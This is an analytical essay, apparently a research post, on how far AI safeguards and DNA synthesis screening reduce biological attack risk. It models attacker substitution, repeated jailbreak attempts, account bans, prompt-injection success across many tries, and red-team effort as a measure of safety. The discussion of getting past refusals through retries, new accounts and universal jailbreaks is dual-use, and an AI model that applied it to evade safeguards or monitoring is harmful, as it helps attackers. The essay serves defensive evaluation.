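Participants also considered the effect of safeguards if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert's forecast was 1.25 percent without new safeguards. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept the most advanced models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material also screened both customers and orders.

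Together, the measures remove 68 percent of the risk in the scenario and about 89 percent of the increase over the baseline. These experts evidently thought that safeguards can be worth having even if they don't stop everybody. Some of the benefit would come from screening orders, which can stop attackers who never use AI, so the 89 percent is not an estimate of the effect of jailbreak protection alone. Participants at a meeting whose conclusions the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published also favoured layers of defence, including model safeguards, supplier screening and outbreak preparations.

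Conditional forecasts like these are unreliable. If the experts had fully believed their own answers, they should have raised their estimates for 2028 towards 1.5 percent after the news about o3. Yet a later survey by the same institute, which began after August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later survey used a different sample and counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Still, forecasters seem to have been less alarmed by a model passing a written virology test than the first survey implied.

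### A trial with novices

Tests of what a model knows don't measure whether people can use that knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes this point and argues that researchers should study the whole chain of an attack, including materials, skills and facilities. The best evidence on skills comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Righetti was one of the researchers.

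The trial put 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. The models ran without their safety classifiers because the trial was meant to measure the help that safeguards would otherwise restrict.

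Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. If the true figure is 1.4, a perfect safeguard could lower novices' success on such a task by about 30 percent.

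Participants with AI did tend to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI than without it. But the models often gave incorrect technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 were some way from Righetti's AI scenario, though they do not rule it out. The scenario requires a rise of 10 percentage points in a longer and more demanding test. The trial's main comparison was so imprecise that AI could have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent, a rise of that size. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

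Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 percent completion without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. These errors are a reason to be cautious about expert estimates of laboratory success, including those behind Righetti's model.

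Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median forecast in that case was 0.7 percent, only a little more than twice the original 0.3 percent, even though the novices' success rate was five times as high with AI.

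Righetti's point values suggest this is because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. If everyone else became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the total risk would rise 2.2-fold. The agreement may be partly luck, since Parry and colleagues count accidents as well as attacks, but both results imply that novices account for a small share of the baseline risk.

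### How firm the estimates are

Forecasters disagree widely about the overall risk. In the first survey that Parry and colleagues report, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts an earlier set of forecasts into annual risks of an engineered disease killing more than 1 percent of the world's population. Subject experts put the risk at 0.18 percent a year up to 2030 and 0.35 percent from then until 2050, while superforecasters put it at 0.04 and 0.06 percent. The Federation of American Scientists notes that gaps in the data make it hard to set a credible baseline for measuring change.

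The number of unreported attempts is also unknown. Righetti found about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If all the attempts in Righetti's AI scenario were also 30 times as common as assumed, the annual risk would be about 34 percent, and halving the number of attackers would still cut that risk by 45 percent. If many hidden attempts had occurred without causing an epidemic, that would also suggest that each attempt is less likely to succeed than assumed in the model.

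Each group's share of the risk is much less certain than the near-proportionality. Righetti's range for PhDs' willingness to attack is 0.03 to 3 per million a year. If every other value stays the same, PhDs account for 19 percent of the baseline risk at the bottom of that range and 96 percent at the top. With AI help, they account for between 2 and 68 percent.

This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much risk an AI safeguard could remove. A perfect safeguard would remove 94 percent of the risk in the AI scenario if PhDs' willingness is at the low end, because nearly all the risk then comes from people whom AI has made far more capable. That falls to 65 percent at the high end, where much of the risk comes from people who could succeed without AI. Righetti expects willingness to be harder to estimate than the other factors, although governments may hold private information that would help.

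## Attackers who switch to another model or supplier

Those figures assume that an attacker who gets no help from a safeguarded AI model gets none from any other. But the attacker might switch to a model with weaker safeguards, just as a buyer refused by one laboratory supplier might try another. *Substitution* means switching from a blocked route, supplier or model to one that is still available.

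Suppose 100 attackers want a product that ten companies sell, and eight of the ten screen their customers and turn every attacker away. If each attacker picks a company at random and gives up when refused, screening stops about 80 of them, in proportion to the share of companies that screen. If the attackers can find out which two companies don't screen, screening stops almost nobody, which is the weakest-link rule again. Most real cases fall between the two, because searching takes time and can be dangerous.

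If there are many suppliers, 80 percent of them screen, and an attacker has time to try three at random, the chance that all three screen is 0.8³, so screening stops 51 percent of attackers. If attackers have time for ten tries, screening stops 11 percent.

Now suppose that attackers have plenty of time, but that each refusal carries a probability d of ending the attempt, perhaps because the supplier calls the police. Let s be the share of suppliers that screen. Each try ends the search if the supplier does not screen, which has probability 1 − s, or if the attacker is refused and caught, which has probability sd. The share of attackers who eventually get the product is therefore

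(1 − s)/(1 − s + sd)

The table shows the share who do not.

| Chance that a refusal ends the attempt (d) | Stopped if 50% of suppliers screen | Stopped if 80% screen | Stopped if 95% screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 29% | 66% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

When one refusal in ten ends the attempt, raising coverage from 50 to 80 percent stops another 20 attackers in 100, and raising it from 80 to 95 percent stops another 37. Each additional supplier that screens therefore stops more attackers when coverage is already high. Better reporting can also help by raising d, the share of refusals that end the attempt. At 80 percent coverage, raising d from 10 to 25 percent stops another 21 attackers in 100 without requiring more suppliers to screen.

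### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known evidence on substitution comes from aircraft hijackings. American airports began using metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that followed several kinds of attack at once to see whether one kind rose when another fell.

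*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that airport metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Threats and attacks on diplomats fell, but attacks in those three categories combined rose by about five a quarter. Counting only hijackings would have missed that increase and made the policy look very successful.

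After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds increased. Sandler considers these replacement attacks more harmful to society than the ones the barriers prevented, and favours policies that reduce terrorists' resources, because these should reduce attacks of every kind.

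CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review of five studies of airport security by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. On average, the studies found about six fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so the results are consistent with either a moderate fall or a moderate rise. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, which makes them closer to repeated analyses of one period than to independent tests.

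How far attackers switch probably depends on what they want. Many hijackers of the period wanted to get to Cuba, so assassination would not have served their purpose. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely, and that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Studies of ordinary crime also find that displacement is far from inevitable, and that crimes a measure did not target sometimes fall as well.

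A kidnapping could replace a hijacking fairly well for a group that wanted hostages or publicity. Someone who wants to kill a million people has fewer alternatives. If a safeguard leads that person to give up on a pathogen and use a gun, the number of attacks stays the same but the catastrophic risk falls. Switching to another AI model or DNA supplier is different because the attacker keeps the original plan. The hijacking studies are good evidence that attackers adapt, but they provide little information about how many would switch models or suppliers.

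### Treating attackers as if they were earthquakes

A risk model that ignores substitution will overstate what a safeguard achieves. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of terrorists using them. Its inputs included experts' estimates of the probability that terrorists would make each choice. A National Research Council committee reviewed the model and in 2008 called this "a fundamental problem". The committee thought the analysis should instead calculate these probabilities from what the attacker wants and can see of the defences.

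*The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, notes that strengthening buildings does not change the probability of an earthquake, but terrorists can change their plans when they learn that a target has become harder to hit. For example, because the United States has publicly stockpiled smallpox vaccine, the chapter says a rational terrorist would probably choose something other than smallpox.

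To see how large the error could be, suppose agent A would kill 10,000 people, agent B would kill 4,000, and every attacker prefers A. A vaccine then makes A harmless. If we assume the probability of each attack stays fixed, the vaccine appears to prevent all the expected deaths. If every attacker switches to B and succeeds as often, it prevents 60 percent of them. That is still a large benefit, because B is less deadly than A.

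The committee also found mathematical mistakes in the model and advised the department not to base decisions on it until they were corrected. It suggested three replacements. In one, the defender makes visible investments, the attacker responds to them, and the defender then handles the attack with what those investments provided.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how the same mistake can lead a defender to protect the wrong thing. In its example, plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. An attacker who has to choose on the odds alone will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

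But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Four times in ten it won't, and the attacker turns to A. Concentrating the defence on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting it saves 576,000. The gap widens if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. Expected deaths are then 342,000 with the defence concentrated on B and 144,000 with it split. In this example, splitting is never much worse than concentrating and is sometimes far better, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn should probably split the defence.

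Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that the probability of an attack, like any other probability, depends on what the analyst currently knows. The disagreement does not make probabilities useless.

An analyst can still re-estimate the probability of each attack for each possible defence. Brown and Cox object that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not. That is a good reason to try a range of assumptions about switching. The expected number of successes, λ, remains the right quantity as long as its estimate after a safeguard includes the attackers who have moved elsewhere.

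### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order sell mainly to researchers. Some screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen, and a long-standing industry estimate is that they have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

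For an attacker who can switch suppliers, the number of suppliers that do not screen matters more than their share of the market. Suppose five large companies hold 80 percent of the market and screen, while 20 small ones share the rest and do not. An attacker who chooses a supplier as a typical customer would has an 80 percent chance of being screened, but one who picks a company at random has only a 20 percent chance.

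*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, measures coverage by the share of companies instead. Its targets are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also proposes "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker cannot easily identify the suppliers that might let an order through. According to the table above, 80 percent coverage with ambiguity would stop 29 percent of persistent attackers if one refusal in ten ended the attempt, and 67 percent if half did. The same coverage without ambiguity would stop very few.

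On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Certified suppliers must verify customers, use screening software that a federal agency has tested, and report flagged orders. The software must also report these orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which should raise the chance that a refusal has consequences.

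The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines may run a job only if approved screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under set conditions. Without this rule, an attacker could avoid the suppliers altogether.

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that firms that screen have had to compete with firms that don't. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November 2026.

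Certification removes some of the ambiguity about which suppliers screen. A university has to know which suppliers it may use, so an attacker can probably find out too, and can guess that the others are less likely to screen. Some uncertified suppliers will screen anyway, so some ambiguity remains. A rule that covered every supplier would remove the problem within the United States.

Attackers could still turn to foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening further, because foreign companies want American customers.

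As Ben_N argues, checks on physical materials, such as DNA screening, depend much less than AI model safeguards on whether models are open or closed. An attacker who has switched to an unguarded model still has to obtain the materials.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Switching between AI models is easier than switching between DNA suppliers. Trying another model takes minutes, and the police seldom get involved after a refusal, so d in the table is close to zero. Capability is the main limit on switching, because the unguarded model may be less useful than the one that refused.

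Open-weight models matter most here because users can remove their safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by about a year in late 2024 and by about three months in October 2025, but it used a different measure for each estimate. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind.

Open-weight models' lag in dangerous capabilities could be longer or shorter than their general lag. If they follow OpenAI's o3 by three to twelve months on the virology test it passed in April 2025, they reached its level between July 2025 and April 2026. Closed models have improved since then. Ben_N cites a score of 52 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, at the top of the range of human experts who had taken the test.

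Government tests have found large differences in safeguards between models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable than training a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on filtered data. The models' knowledge of biological threats stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, and their general abilities hardly suffered. But the models could still use dangerous information they were given. Filtering therefore seems to help most against attackers who don't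 already know where to find that information.

If every open-weight developer filtered its training data, open-weight models might fall further behind closed models in biology than in other subjects, and safeguards on closed models would reduce risk more. But if one capable developer does not filter, attackers can choose its model.

### What six months are worth

Risk analysts call the danger that a model's release adds to what is already available its *marginal risk*. When attackers can switch to a substitute, a safeguard on the model can remove only this marginal risk. In Righetti's scenario, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.17 percent without AI help and 1.4 percent with it. If an unguarded model already supplied half of that increase, even a perfect safeguard on the best model would leave the risk at about 0.8 percent. That is a 44 percent reduction, half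 of what the safeguard would achieve without the substitute.

Now suppose there is no substitute today, but an equally capable unguarded model will arrive in six months and every attacker will then use it. A perfect safeguard prevents half a year's worth of the increase, or about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The proportional benefit depends on the period:

| Period | Risk without the safeguard | Risk with it | Fall |
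|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7% | 0.1% | 87% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 2.2% | 22% |
| 10 years | 13% | 13% | 4% |

The absolute benefit is almost the same in every row and is proportional to the lag, so a three-month lag would halve it.

This calculation may overstate the benefit, because some attackers would wait. If half of the blocked attackers returned with the new model and did as well as they would have done before, the benefit would be halved. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one model. Developers keep releasing more capable ones, and if each has strong safeguards, attackers stay about six months behind. That lag would keep the risk that AI adds 29 percent lower at any given time if the risk doubles every year, and 50 percent lower if it doubles every six months.

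Defenders can also use the months before attackers have an equally good model to work on vaccines and detection with the guarded one, and lawmakers can use them to extend DNA screening. A short-lived safeguard is therefore worth more when people use the delay.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has none

The same reasoning gives developers an excuse to weaken their safeguards, which may seem to achieve nothing if a rival has already released an equally capable model without any. The large AI companies have allowed for this situation in their safety policies.

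The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

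Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says they are much less valuable to society if only some companies adopt them. It adds that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on what other companies do.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

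There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Safeguards block some legitimate researchers and slow the model down. If attackers really can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguards cause these problems without improving safety. They may also weaken the more careful company by driving customers to a careless rival.

But every developer can make this argument about the others. Suppose two equally capable models are both unguarded and attackers switch freely between them. Restoring the safeguards on only one would leave Righetti's figure for annual risk at 1.4 percent, so each model's marginal risk is zero, and each developer can truthfully say that its own safeguards would make no difference. Restoring both would cut the risk to 0.17 percent, a reduction of almost nine tenths.

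The claim of no added risk also depends on nearly all attackers switching. Suppose 40 percent of attackers stay with the model they already use, split evenly among four models. If one developer drops its safeguards because another of the four models has none, a further 10 percent of all attackers get help from AI. This adds about 0.12 percentage points to the annual risk, more than two thirds of the total risk without AI.

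Small allowed increases in risk can also compound. If each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 5 percent, ten releases can raise it by 63 percent, because each increase becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and warned that standards could weaken collectively if companies measure risk relative to their competitors. They favour an explicit limit on the probability and severity of harm, because outsiders can see when a company changes it. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on setting such limits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company that uses an exception written into its framework has arguably not violated it.

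Such a clause would do less damage if it applied only to a rival model that people can already use, and only after someone other than the developer had confirmed that the two models were equally dangerous. It should also lapse when the rival company adds safeguards. This can work for a closed model, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded.

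## Refusal rates and repeated attempts

A developer that keeps its safeguards still needs to know how many attackers they stop. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, because it counts requests, usually with one answer to each, and an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. A model that declines 99 percent of the harmful requests in a test may therefore stop fewer than 99 percent of attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical test, in which Anthropic gave the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model on its own avoided helping with the harm in 94.7 percent of its answers. The share was 99.5 percent on the claude.ai website, where the model has standing instructions for handling such requests. Neither figure reflects the effect of the classifiers that Anthropic adds when it releases the model. When the model acted as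 an agent, able to run programs or operate a computer, it refused 90 percent of malicious coding requests and 86 percent of malicious computer tasks.

These rates depend heavily on which requests are in the test. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below another Anthropic model, Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It often refused the question itself but then added practical details meant to make drug use safer, which Anthropic's strict grading counted as failures. These failures are poor evidence of how the model would respond to requests about weapons.

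OpenAI used a harder test made up of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", but that figure does not cover attackers who use other jailbreaks.

### What another try is worth

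Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the formula for catastrophic risk with tries in place of attackers. With a refusal rate of 99 percent, q is 1 percent. The chance of at least one success is then about 10 percent in 10 tries, 63 percent in 100, and 95 percent in 300.

Now suppose the model responds to a given request the same way every time. It answers one request in 100 and refuses the other 99. The refusal rate is still 99 percent, but repeating a refused request never gets an answer.

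Real models fall between these extremes. Their output is partly random, so the same request can get different answers, but some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a model answers a tenth of harmful requests on 10 percent of tries and never answers the rest. Its refusal rate is again 99 percent. After 100 tries at each request, nearly all of that tenth have succeeded at least once and none of the others have, so the share of requests that have succeeded levels off at 10 percent.

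For a given refusal rate, repetition helps an attacker less when requests differ more in how likely they are to get through. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than any of these figures, because later tries are more likely to work than the first.

### Results by number of tries

Most published results that count attempts concern *prompt injection*, not misuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in misuse, so the success rates do not carry over. The results still help show how close repeated attempts are to being independent.

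The table gives results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and the others from Anthropic's system card. The last column extrapolates from the one-try rate to repeated tries, assuming that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed.

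| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | Most tries reported | Same number, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 tries) | 99% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.6% | – | 4.8% (100 tries) | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 tries) | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 tries) | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 tries) | 1.5% |

For Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, ten tries did almost as well as ten independent tries would have (38 percent), but 100 tries did much worse than 100 independent tries would have. Repeated attacks evidently kept failing in some of the test scenarios. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was closer to the fixed extreme. A hundred tries raised its success rate eightfold, while independent tries would have raised it about 75-fold.

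The three newer models were tested differently, so their rates can't be compared with those of the first two. Over 15 tries, their success rates rose to between two thirds and four fifths of the figure for independent tries, but 15 tries are too few to show where the rates level off. Fable 5.1 dates from September 2026, and Anthropic announced its successor that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

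The same model's resistance to attack can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first try and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 tries. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1 percent.

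Few developers publish such curves. According to a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic reported results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI reported a single score, and Google reported no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

There is less evidence on misuse itself. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. The author informally judged that about 42 percent of the goals got at least one useful answer. If all the goals had been equally hard, a refusal rate of about 99.5 percent per attempt would have produced that result.

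When the same answers were scored more crudely, by checking only for stock refusal phrases, the figure was 100 percent, because every goal got at least one answer without such a phrase, though some of those answers were incoherent. Repeated attempts magnify grading mistakes as well as real failures. If a grader wrongly counts 5 percent of refusals as successes, 99 percent of requests will appear to have succeeded at least once after 100 tries.

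Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for two of 100 queries with both harmful and legitimate uses. This is a good result against a persistent attacker, but an attacker with a true success rate of 3 percent on harmful queries would still fail on all 100 about one time in 20.

### Bans that last

Tests like these usually let the attacker continue after every failure. Anthropic points out that outside a test, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is then q/(q + (1 − q)b). The same formula applies to an attacker who tries one DNA supplier after another. If q is 1 percent and b is 20 percent, that chance is only 4.8 percent.

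But a banned attacker may open another account. Each account lasts about five tries on average, so 20 accounts allow nearly 100 tries and bring the chance of success back to about 63 percent.

| Refusal rate | 100 tries, no bans | One account, 20% chance of a ban per failure | 20 accounts, same chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 4.8% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

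For an attacker with one account, raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of success almost tenfold. If tries are independent and the attacker can always open another account, they will eventually succeed at any refusal rate below 100 percent, and a higher rate only delays this. Raising the refusal rate therefore matters most when bans last, which usually requires identity checks.

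Clymer and colleagues propose testing bans separately from the other safeguards. In their main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores, but lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that determines how much time to add. This avoids a misleadingly good result in which testers find few jailbreaks because they keep losing their accounts.

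A developer can also make later tries less likely to succeed without closing the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If the first failure led to a flag, and the flag cut the chance of success per try from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 10 percent instead of 63 percent. The attacker could still escape the flag by opening another account, so this measure also depends on knowing who the user is.

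Stricter bans also affect innocent users. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of harmless test requests on sensitive subjects. If every refusal carried a 20 percent chance of a ban, a researcher who asked 100 such questions would have a 7 percent chance of losing the account. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore acts only on repeated suspicious requests. It starts with a temporary suspension and a warning, and has a person review the worst cases before reporting anyone to the police.

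### When one answer is not enough

So far, an attacker has needed only one answer to succeed. A biological or cyber attack would probably require many, which makes bans more effective. Suppose the attacker needs five answers, with the same 1 percent chance of success per try and 20 percent chance of a ban per failure. The chance of getting all five on one account is about one in four million. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts will eventually get all five, but only after about 100 bans on average.

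A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because after the first success the attacker can almost always get the other four answers too. The chance of getting all five on one account is then close to 4.8 percent again.

Successful requests can also expose an attacker. OpenAI runs automated systems on GPT-5.6 that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, including patterns that no single exchange would reveal. If each answer the attacker obtained had an independent 10 percent chance of leading to detection, an attacker who needed 20 answers would face an 88 percent chance of detection.

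A test for a long project should therefore measure how much of the project the model will help with. Clymer and colleagues have testers work through a set of requests that represents a route to harm. They grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Two models with the same refusal rate could score very differently if one answers scattered requests and the other answers every request from the few people who find the right jailbreak.

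### From a small test to millions of uses

A test usually contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while people send the leading models billions of requests a day. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would refuse all 1,000 about one time in 20. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce 3,000 harmful answers. After 6,000 attempts failed in a public prompt-injection challenge, the programmer Willison (2026) similarly wrote that this gives no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

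In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a harmful answer one time in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, but it will probably look safe if the tester asks only once. The formula for the chance of passing an attack step with several routes then also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer from many requests, using one elicitation probability for each request.

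Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to get a harmful answer, and a million requests will probably include worse ones than any in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises with the number of requests, with each tenfold increase multiplying the logarithm of that probability by roughly the same fraction.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues estimate the trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

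To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to make predictions for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72 percent were.

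The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the chance that it would give any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

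Jones and colleagues forecast to at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would require an enormous number of requests.

The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the simulated attackers did not learn from refusals. Real attackers do learn, and a jailbreak invented after the test may work far better than any in it. Such forecasts are therefore more trustworthy for careless or casual misuse than for a determined attacker, and a developer would have to update them as new kinds of request appear.

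## Jailbreak resistance measured as time and effort

A refusal rate also leaves out how much time and money an attacker must spend to find a working jailbreak. Two models may each refuse 99 percent of the jailbreak attempts in a test, but an attacker might break one in minutes and need weeks for the other.

Measuring resistance in time and effort also makes it possible to compare it with what the attacker gains. If a model would save a novice two months of work, but getting past its safeguards takes three, the novice would finish sooner without the model.

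### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues base their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on this comparison. They imagine a company whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice with less than $30,000 to spend cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the expected harm from releasing the assistant stays below a threshold.

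The company first pays a group of people, called a red team, to attack its safeguards. The testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how many answers each tester has after each hour, which gives one curve per tester. The company then adds time for account bans and fits a single trend to all the curves. The trend gives E(r), the total time an attacker loses to the safeguards in getting r answers.

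The testers may take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and may use jailbreaks they find online. A real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages, so the test probably underestimates how long the attacker would be delayed.

Next come curves that link the time a novice spends on an attack to the chance of success. Experts draw one curve for a novice with no AI model and another for a novice with an unprotected model. Safeguards stretch the second curve. If a novice uses Q answers a day, progress that took r/Q days with the unprotected model now takes r/Q + E(r) days:

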